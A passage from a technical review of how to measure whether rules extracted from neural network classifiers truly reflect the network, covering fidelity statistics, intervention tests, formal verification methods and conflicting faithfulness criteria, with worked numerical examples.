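Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the rules and the network gave their answers independently, each with its usual share of every class. (*Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) uses kappa for the same reason, because its classes differ in size.) The extracted rules also answer "like" about 71% of the time, so p_e = 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.588. The reported fidelity of 0.980 then gives

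κ = (0.980 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.95

Rounding could move this by less than 0.01. "Always like" has a kappa of 0, so the base rate doesn't explain the result away.

When a class is rare, a rule set can agree with the network on nearly every case and still miss that class entirely. Suppose a network flags 1.4% of firms as likely to default, which is the share of defaults in the Italian data. (The real model probably flags more, because Fabbretti and colleagues tuned its threshold to catch defaults.) A rule set that answers "no default" for every firm agrees with this network 98.6% of the time. Balanced fidelity, the measure in the DEXiRE-EVO study, gives flagged and unflagged firms equal weight, so this rule set scores only (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

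| Rule set | Plain fidelity | Balanced fidelity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food study, "always like" | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Food study, extracted rules (USE) | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1.4% flagged, rules never fire | 0.986 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.4% flagged, rules match 85.6% of each group | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.12 |

The last row uses DEXiRE-EVO's average balanced fidelity. Rules like these would flag 15% of firms, 11 times as many as the network. Kappa reflects this but balanced fidelity doesn't, so both are worth reporting. Balanced fidelity is also imprecise when the rare class is small. With 14 flagged firms in the sample, one more match among them raises it by 0.036.

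ECLAIRE's rules for histological tumour subtypes had a fidelity of 89.4%, but 91.3% of the samples belong to one class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues don't report how often the network predicted each class, so a rule that always predicts the majority class might have matched the network just as often. For this task they prefer the area under the ROC curve, on which a constant answer scores 50%. ECLAIRE's rules scored 77.4% against the true labels, so they distinguish the classes to some extent.

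### Where the disagreements fall

Rules with an overall fidelity of 0.98 can still agree with the network much less often on the cases that matter most. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions of fidelity for single classes, single rules and the neighbourhood of a single input.

Kopanja and colleagues' tree learner, also called CORTEX, shows why fidelity should be reported separately for each class. It penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily. With 10 cases in one class and 90 in the other, mistaking a rare case for a common one carries a penalty of 10, and the reverse carries a penalty of about 1.1. A leaf then gets the rare label when more than 10% of its cases are rare. Such rules can match more of the network's rare answers but fewer of its common ones, so balanced fidelity can rise while plain fidelity falls. Kopanja and colleagues report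 only plain fidelity. They also count it as an advantage that CORTEX can identify rare cases that the network misclassifies. This helps improve the network, but every such correction is a disagreement, so it makes the rules a worse description of the network.

Precision measures how often a single rule agrees with the network. In an ordered list, the count should include only the inputs that reach the rule, because earlier rules decide the others.

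#### The network's errors

People often want an explanation because they suspect the network is wrong. With two classes, published averages are enough to estimate how often the rules make the same mistakes. Let e_N and e_R be the error rates of the network and the rules, and d the share of inputs on which they disagree. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

share of the network's errors that the rules repeat = (e_N + e_R − d) / (2e_N)

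For the USE model in the food study, the rules agree with the network on (0.024 + 0.0237 − 0.020) / 0.048, or about 58%, of its mistakes and on 99% of the cases it gets right. The same formula gives 52% of mistakes for skip-gram, 44% for BERT and 35% for CBOW, though the error rates are so small that rounding can shift these figures by several points. So for roughly half of the network's mistakes, the rule set gives the other answer and can't explain the one the user received.

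#### Borderline and unfamiliar inputs

Agreement is also likely to be lower near the decision boundary, where the network's probabilities are close to 0.5. Suppose the rules match the network on 99% of 900 clear cases and 70% of 100 borderline ones. Overall fidelity is 0.96, but 0.70 is the relevant figure for someone asking what change would have reversed a borderline decision. It is easy to compute fidelity separately for each range of network probabilities. For a single decision, an analyst can make many slightly altered copies of the input and measure agreement on those.

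Fidelity can fall sharply on data unlike the training data. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. Part of this drop may arise because the network's outputs vary less in that group, which would lower R² even if the surrogate's errors were no larger. For the highest-income tenth, R² was still about 0.65 even though the surrogate predicted real prices better than the network did, so stable fidelity doesn't mean that the network still works well.

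NeuroRule's breast cancer results show a similar fall in fidelity. In the split that held back the most extreme cases, the network classified every ordinary test case correctly, so the concise rules' accuracy of 0.947 on those cases is also their fidelity. On the held-back cases, the accuracies of the rules and the network imply a fidelity of at most 0.834.

Kopanja and colleagues measure robustness by comparing the rules' answers before and after adding noise to the inputs. The test should also run the network on the noisy inputs. On the mushroom dataset, REFNE produced no rules, so it had a fidelity of 0 but a perfect robustness score of 1.0.

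### Variation between runs

Cross-validation gives one fidelity per fold, and the spread matters as much as the average. ECLAIRE's fidelity was 94.7% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points when predicting the immunohistochemical subtype of breast tumours, and 55.7% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points on letter recognition. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds makes the average look more certain than it is, because the folds share most of their training data.

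The extracted rules can vary even when their fidelity is stable. Two rule sets that each match the same network on 98% of inputs must agree with each other on at least 96%, but they might share no conditions. On the tumour task, ECLAIRE produced an average of 48 rules, with a standard deviation of 15.

Each fold usually has its own network, so this variation may come partly from the networks and partly from the extraction. Earlier work on REM-D attributed the method's widely varying rule counts to differences between networks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that REM-D itself is responsible, because it multiplies small differences between trees at every substitution. On the tumour task, REM-D averaged 1,573 rules with a standard deviation of 2,936. Its rule count varied far more than ECLAIRE's, which supports their view. A direct test would keep one network fixed, repeat the extraction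 on resampled data, and compare the resulting rules.

### Fidelity and rule length

Fidelity figures are hard to compare without the size of the rule set. These are averages from the study by Kopanja and colleagues:

| Method | Wine: rules | Wine: fidelity | Page_blocks: rules | Page_blocks: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 2 | 0.469 | 4 | 0.111 |
| CORTEX | 22 | 0.857 | 18 | 0.979 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 144 | 1.000 | 34 | 1.000 |
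| C4.5-PANE | 805 | 0.937 | 694 | 0.980 |
| REFNE | 6,308 | 0.554 | 2,326 | 0.343 |

On page_blocks, CORTEX's 18 rules agree with the network about as often as C4.5-PANE's 694. On wine, the longer rule set's agreement is eight points higher. The table probably overstates agreement for the larger trees because the same data was used for fitting and testing, so the gap could be smaller on new wines.

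(The table leaves out TREPAN because its rule counts look like an error. They average between 1,505 and 1,530 on all eight datasets, with a standard deviation of 885 each time. A counter that grew by about 30 rules per run and never returned to zero would produce this pattern.)

Varying the length of the rule set within one method is more useful. An analyst can extract rule sets of several sizes, plot held-out fidelity against the number of conditions, and choose the size beyond which extra conditions add little fidelity.

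### Training the same learner on the true labels

Rules written without any knowledge of the network can also have high fidelity if both are accurate. The USE network and its rules are each right about 97.6% of the time, and any two classifiers that accurate must agree on at least 95.2% of cases.

The control is to train the same rule learner on the true labels and measure how often its rules agree with the network. If they agree as often as the extracted rules do, extracting rules from the network has not improved fidelity. Contreras and colleagues didn't run this control, so part of the 0.980 fidelity may reflect how predictable the simulated tastes are.

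Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran half of it. They trained C5.0, their tree learner, on the true labels, but reported only its accuracy and not its agreement with the network. All figures here are accuracies on the true labels:

| Task | C5.0 on true labels | C5.0 on network's answers | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, two relevant features | 52.6% | 52.6% | 91.8% |
| Tumours, immunohistochemical subtype | 91.1% | 92.7% | 94.1% |
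| Tumours, histological subtype | 89.7% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 81.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 91.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Letter recognition | 63.1% | 60.8% | 55.7% |

ECLAIRE beats direct learning on three tasks and loses on three, so going through the network doesn't reliably produce a better classifier.

The accuracies set limits on fidelity. On the immunohistochemical task, the network was right 97.9% of the time and the directly trained rules 91.1%, so they must disagree on at least 6.8% of cases. The directly trained rules' fidelity therefore can't exceed 93.2%, and the rules ECLAIRE extracted from the network reached 94.7%, at least 1.5 points higher. On MAGIC, the limits are too wide to tell whether extraction improved fidelity.

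The same arithmetic can reveal misprints. The paper gives the MiniBooNE network an accuracy of 97.9%, which would mean that the network disagrees with ECLAIRE's rules on at least 6.5% of cases. But the reported fidelity of 94.6% means that they disagree on only 5.4%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Kodavanti and colleagues compared NeuroRule with EVOTER, the same evolutionary learner trained on true labels, on three splits of each of three datasets. NeuroRule's rules were more accurate in seven of the nine comparisons on ordinary test data and in eight of nine on extreme cases. The researchers suggest that the network smooths out noise in the labels. But when they also rewarded short rules, NeuroRule's rules were more accurate in only four of nine comparisons on each kind of data. Short rules are less able to fit noise anyway, which may be why the network's smoothing no longer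 helped.

On the breast cancer split where the network made no errors, accuracy and fidelity are the same, so rules trained directly on the data can be fully compared with rules extracted from the network. Without the reward for short rules, the extracted rules matched the network on 94.7% of cases and the directly trained rules on 94.4%. With the reward, they matched it on 94.7% and 95.3%. Rules trained without the network therefore matched its answers about as well as rules extracted from it. In a case like this, it would be more accurate to present the rules as a description of the data, which the network also fits.

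### A reporting checklist

Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose a standard card for explanations of medical AI, with one part for the method and its limits and another for test results. For extracted rules, a short version could contain:

- the definition of fidelity, the number and source of the test inputs, and whether the rule learner or the network had already used them
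- coverage, the default class, and the procedure for conflicting rules
- plain fidelity with its margin of error, next to the score of a constant rule, plus kappa and balanced fidelity
- agreement for each class, on the network's errors, near the decision boundary and on shifted data, with the number of cases in each group
- the fidelity of the same learner trained on the true labels
- fidelity and the number of conditions for every run, including failed ones

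## Testing whether the rules describe how the network decides

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when 10A + 0B − 5 is above zero, so it ignores B and answers "yes" whenever A is 1. In the available data, A and B are always equal, and a rule learner happens to produce the rule IF B THEN yes.

| A | B | Occurs in the data | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
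| off | off | yes | no | no |
| on | on | yes | yes | yes |
| on | off | no | yes | no |
| off | on | no | no | yes |

The rule's fidelity is 100% on the data and would be the same on any new sample in which A and B agree. If A and B vary independently and each is on half the time, the four rows are equally common and fidelity falls to 50%, no better than chance. Held-out data, kappa and separate scores for each class do not reveal the problem if the test cases have the same overlap as the training cases.

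The food study is open to the same doubt. Contreras and colleagues found that the most common features in their rules closely matched the simulator's settings, which shows that the rules recovered patterns in the data, but the network may have used other features to reach the same answers. For instance, a recipe with gluten has an entry in the allergen column, and its ingredient list also contains words like "flour" or "bread". A rule that tests the column could agree perfectly with a network that ignores the column and relies on the ingredient embedding. The two would differ on a recipe whose allergen entry is missing by mistake, an error that matters to people with allergies.

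### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention test changes an input on purpose and checks whether the network responds as the rules predict:

1. Pick inputs on which a rule fires and the network gives the rule's class.
2. Change one feature so that the rule set's answer changes, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the network on the altered input and record whether its answer changes too.
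4. Do the same with features for which the rules predict no change.

In the example, the rule predicts that switching B changes the answer and switching A doesn't. The network does the opposite, so two altered inputs are enough to show that the rule doesn't describe how the network decides.

An IF-THEN rule by itself means only that its conditions are enough for the answer. An analyst can test this by keeping the conditions fixed and varying everything else. Contreras and colleagues make a stronger claim about umami, that it is a decisive condition, and testing that requires changing the condition itself. For the network above, the rule IF A AND B THEN yes is always correct, but B isn't decisive because switching it off has no effect.

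Altered inputs can be unrealistic. If an analyst changes a recipe's taste from umami to sweet but leaves soy sauce and mushrooms in the ingredients, the result is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's answer may reflect that oddity. Replacing the whole recipe with a real, similar one that isn't umami avoids this problem but changes several features at once. It seems best to do both and to be suspicious of any rule that passes only one test.

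If a network answers "yes" when either A or B is on, and both are on, switching off one doesn't change the answer, even though the network uses both. Correlated features are therefore worth changing in pairs as well as singly.

#### Removing a concept from a hidden layer

For text and images, it is often easier to change the embedding than the input. If v is a concept direction of length 1, this removes the concept from an embedding a:

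a′ = a − (a · v)v

The customer-message example shows why this is a useful check on TCAV. The classifier in that example calls a message urgent when its second coordinate is larger than its first, and the direction for "password problem", (0.8, 0.6), had a misleading TCAV score of 0. Removing that direction from all six messages changes none of the classifier's answers. Message E, for example, moves from (8, 9) to (−1.44, 1.92) and is still urgent. By contrast, removing (−0.71, 0.71), the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest, makes both urgent messages non-urgent.

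An intervention that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that changes something, because the network may hold the same information in another direction. The test also has to use the original network. DEXiRE's activation patterns come from a binary copy, so a successful intervention on the copy would be weak evidence about the original.

Changing only the inputs can't show how the network computes its answer. In the small ECLAIRE example, changing x₂ never alters the network's answer, although both hidden units respond to x₂. Only examining or altering the hidden units would reveal that response.

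### Minimal sets of sufficient concepts

An intervention test covers only the changes that the analyst tries. For a network's last layer, it is possible to calculate the worst case over all changes. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, do this for image classifiers. They treat each unit in the layer before the output as a concept, whether or not a person could name it. For each prediction, they look for a set of units that is:

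- sufficient, so that the predicted class wins whatever values the other units take
- minimal, so that dropping any one unit from the set loses this guarantee

The calculation requires a linear last layer and unit values between 0 and 1. Let wᵢ be unit i's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival class, and d the same difference for the biases. If the units in set S keep their present values xᵢ, the predicted class leads the rival by at least

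d + Σ xᵢwᵢ (units in S) + Σ min(0, wᵢ) (all other units)

Each unit outside S takes whichever value, 0 or 1, is worse for the predicted class. Suppose three units have values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and weight differences of 4, 2 and −1, and d = −1. The actual lead is −1 + 3.6 + 1 − 0.2 = 3.4. With only the 0.9 unit fixed, the smallest possible lead is −1 + 3.6 + 0 − 1 = 1.6, so fixing this unit alone guarantees the prediction. With only the other two fixed, the smallest possible lead is −1 + 0 + 1 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the prediction could change.

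The search starts with all the units and removes them one at a time, as long as the lead over every rival stays positive. It always removes a unit that has no effect on the answer. In the example with A and B, it would keep A and drop B, even though no data separates them. When one unit backs up another, so that either is enough, it would keep only one, and which one depends on the order of removal.

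Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on pictures of cats, dogs and birds, using a layer with 512 units. The most careful search kept 354 units on average and took about a third of a second per picture. A faster search kept 372 units and took six milliseconds, while removing units in arbitrary order kept 434. The three approaches therefore kept between 69% and 85% of the layer to maintain the guarantee.

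An explanation with 354 unnamed parts is too hard to understand. The number is high partly because the guarantee covers every combination of values between 0 and 1, including many that no picture would produce. To make the result visible, Hoarau and colleagues trace the selected units back to the pixels and draw a heatmap. However, the guarantee applies to the units, not the highlighted pixels, because changing the rest of the picture can also change the selected units.

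Hoarau and colleagues also explain a slightly different classifier from the one they first trained. They replaced the two layers after the image features with a single linear layer, which they trained separately. Someone applying this method to a finished network would have to check how often the new version gives the same answers as the original.

### Guarantees in terms of the inputs

#### NN2Rules

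Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, extract rules that agree with the network on every possible input. The network must have two classes and categorical inputs, so numbers such as age have to go into bins before training. The hidden units use ReLU, the function max(0, z), which outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. (For logistic units, the method first approximates the activation with a step.)

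A ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum, so the possible inputs fall into regions where the unit's output is linear. NN2Rules writes these regions as rules for the first layer, combines them layer by layer, and keeps the regions where the final output is positive.

Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let m be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After some simplification, the hidden units are

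h₁ = max(0, 3r + m − 3)

h₂ = max(0, r + m − 1)

and the answer is "ripe" when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is at least zero. Both units are 0 for a yellow tomato and for a small red one, which gives −1. Both are 1 for a medium or big red tomato, which gives 1. The rule is therefore IF red AND NOT small THEN ripe. It is correct for all six kinds of tomato, though it doesn't show that the network checks the same thing twice.

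The exact rule lists were long, even though the networks in the experiments had hidden layers of only six and three units. The table also shows the results when Lal and Mithal keep only the rules that fire on at least one training example.

| Dataset | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the shorter list | Shorter list's fidelity | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
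| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For census income, the exact list is seven times longer than a list of the 1,793 distinct positive training cases. Lal and Mithal attribute some of the length to their algorithm, which must test the features in a fixed order and so splits one broad rule into several narrow ones.

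The shorter lists lose more than their overall fidelity suggests. On the car data, removing 19 of 182 rules leaves a list that matches the network on only 7 of the network's 13 errors, or about half. A surrogate tree in the style of TREPAN matches it on 5 (38.5%), a difference of only two cars.

#### Logic solvers

With continuous inputs there are infinitely many cases, so a program can't check them one by one. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use a logic solver that can handle inequalities, and explain one decision at a time:

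1. Write the network as a set of constraints, and add the constraint that its answer differs from the one it gave.
2. Add the values of the chosen input. The constraints now contradict one another, and the solver proves this.
3. Extract from the proof a looser condition on the inputs that still rules out a different answer. The technique is Craig interpolation.

Any input that satisfies the extracted condition is guaranteed to get the same class. This is hard to guarantee because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so 700 hidden units have up to 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the work by looking up which units are on for the chosen input. The solver can try these states first, which doesn't weaken the guarantee. It can also fix some or all units in these states, but the explanation then needs extra conditions that keep them there.

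Their small example has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The network answers "class 1" when h₁ is at least 4h₂. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0. Keeping h₁ on and h₂ off gives conditions that guarantee the answer:

IF 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 AND x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ THEN class 1

This rule relates features to one another, which a rule built from single thresholds can't do. It is also incomplete. The input (1, 2.5, 1) breaks the condition on x₂ but still belongs to class 1, because h₁ = 3 and 4h₂ = 2.

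Of the methods here that guarantee answers in terms of the inputs, this one handles by far the largest networks. Kolárik and colleagues explained decisions about images by networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units. They also tested some networks with 200 units per layer, but several settings timed out. The earlier encoding without information about the units never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four layers. Fixing the units didn't narrow the explanations. In pairwise checks on the smaller heart-attack networks, the explanations with every unit fixed always covered those from a solver that merely tried the same states first.

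These explanations are hard to read because they can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX, an older tool that gives each feature its own range. So Kolárik and colleagues show people what the formula permits, such as how much each pixel of a digit can darken without changing the answer. The fastest setting is less useful, because its explanations usually cover little more than the original input. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its numbers, so the guarantee could fail very close to a class boundary.

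#### Łukasiewicz networks

If the weights are simple enough, the formula can come straight from them. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks towards weights of −1, 0 and 1, with whole-number biases and outputs cut off at 0 and 1. The units can then match the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can be partly true:

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

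x OR y = min(1, x + y)

NOT x = 1 − x

A unit with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 computes an AND if its bias is 1 − p, and an OR if its bias is n. For example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a bias of −1 give x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃. If every unit fits one of these patterns, the formula performs the same calculation as the network, including the intermediate steps. Leandro also proves that shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve this equivalence where the two are added, provided the bias there ends up as −1 or 0. The whole formula is exact only if the other units also fit the patterns.

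In practice, the rules rarely describe exactly how the network decides. Across six small datasets, the only exact formula came from one training run on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark. That run was 97.2% accurate, but the ten runs averaged 71.4%. Two of the three training methods always produce whole-number weights, but the resulting units often don't match any logical connective, so the formula only approximates the network. Accuracy also suffers. On the heart disease data, the three methods averaged between 57% and 61%, while always giving the more common answer scores about 60%.

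Leandro also reports a heart disease formula with five features and 85.0% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the same training method scored exactly 60.0% in all ten runs. The formula presumably comes from another run, and one good run isn't enough to show that the method works.

The formulas are short, but readers may be surprised that their AND can be completely false when every condition is mostly true. If five conditions are each 0.8 true, their AND is max(0, 5 × 0.8 − 4) = 0.

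| Method | Main assumptions | Largest test | Cost in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMUS-Prime | Linear last layer, unit values between 0 and 1 | 512 units in the layer explained | 354 to 434 unnamed units per decision |
| NN2Rules | Categorical inputs, two classes, ReLU units | Hidden layers of six and three units | Up to 12,802 rules |
| Solver with unit states | ReLU or similar units, exact arithmetic | 14 hidden layers of 50 units, some tests with 200 per layer | Up to hundreds of megabytes per decision |
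| Łukasiewicz networks | New training with weights of −1, 0 and 1, two classes | 111 input features | Short formulas, but partial truth to interpret and few exact results |

For a network already in use, the solver is the most realistic of these methods for proving a claim about a single decision. NN2Rules is worth trying on a very small categorical model. For anything larger, intervention tests give weaker evidence but are far easier to run and interpret.

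### Building the rules into the model

Some researchers avoid extraction by designing the classifier around rules. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe a logic explained network, which takes human-named concepts as input and learns to rely on only a few of them. For each class, it adds up the absolute weights leaving concept j to get a total γⱼ, and converts the totals into shares:

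αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the shares concentrate on the concept with the largest total. Training penalises the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is lowest when one concept has a share of 1. The network multiplies each concept by its share divided by the largest share.

Barbiero and colleagues write the rule by rounding each concept and each of the network's answers to yes or no, then listing the combinations that occur in the data. They use AND to join the concepts within each combination that has the answer "yes", and OR to join those combinations. A standard algorithm shortens the result, so that (person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose) becomes "nose".

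The rule can still differ from the network in three ways:

- It omits any concept with a relative share below 0.5, but the network still receives that concept. With τ = 1 and totals of 3 and 2.2, the weaker concept has a relative share of e⁻⁰·⁸ = 0.45. It disappears from the rule while reaching the network at 45% of its value.
- Rounding merges different inputs. Concept scores of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become "no, yes", although the network could treat them differently.
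- Combinations that don't occur in the data are missing. If A and B always agree and the network keeps both, no row shows what happens when they differ.

So even here it is necessary to measure fidelity and to run intervention tests.

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) avoids this gap by having the rule compute the answer. One neural network converts the input into concepts, and another selects a rule from a learned rulebook. Each rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant, and a program applies the selected rule to the concepts.

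A solver can check some of the model's properties before anyone uses it, because the whole rulebook is visible. For example, if the only two rules are "c₁" and "c₁ AND NOT c₂", the model can never answer "yes" without c₁, whichever rule the selector picks. An ordinary network can't be checked in a comparable way on named concepts.

But the selector's choice of rule can determine the answer. Debot and colleagues prove that three trivial rules are enough to produce any answer: always "yes", "yes" if every concept is present, and "yes" if none is. For an object that is red but not round, the selector can get a "yes" from the rule that always gives one, or a "no" from the rule that requires every concept. The rule computes the answer in both cases, but the reason for the answer is that the selector chose that rule. They acknowledge this problem and train the rules to resemble typical combinations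 of concepts. This should make the rules more informative, but the selector remains an opaque network.

A readable last step also doesn't ensure that the learned concepts match their names. The unit named "red" might respond to the green leaves that often surround an apple. Similarly, a proof that the model never answers "apple" when "blue" is active is about the unit named "blue", which may not track the object's colour. High accuracy isn't enough to show that a unit matches its name, because in the experiments on post-hoc concept bottlenecks, random directions classified images almost as well as named concepts. Recolouring the apple and checking whether the "red" unit responds would be a better test.

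### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Even careful tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a small model that shows this. It has four features and a score of 20 when all of them are present. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the score is:

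| Features present | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

An explanation here gives each feature an importance, and its two most important features count as the reason for the answer. Three published criteria judge it as follows:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's stated importance and the drop when it is switched off. Lower is better.
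- Sufficiency is the drop when only the two main features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the two main features are removed. Higher is better.

| Stated importance of features 1 to 4 | Main features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

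Each explanation is best on one criterion. The explanation that predicts every single drop perfectly is the worst on the other two criteria, because features 1 and 2 have very little effect without the other features.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three components of a test:

- the comparisons, or which altered inputs to compare with the original
- the assessment rule, or which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
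- the aggregation, or how to combine the results into one number

They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form and argue that the criteria aren't better or worse measurements of a single quantity. The word "faithful" doesn't determine the three choices, so they have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. This argument is persuasive for tests that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation must also match the computation inside the network, which Shanklin and colleagues treat as a different conception of faithfulness.

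Their analysis covers importance scores and selected features, but the same choices arise for rules. Ordinary fidelity is the proportion of inputs in the data for which the rules and the network give the same class. NN2Rules is designed to match the network on every possible input, so a single mismatch counts as failure. The rule IF B THEN yes scores 100% on the data but 50% over all four combinations, so it fails this stricter test.

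The choice matters in credit, where US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the factors with the largest Shapley contributions, which divide joint effects among the factors involved. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

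The method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. The effect of changing each factor alone seems the better guide for a letter meant to help people find errors, although it would miss a penalty that either of two problems could trigger by itself.
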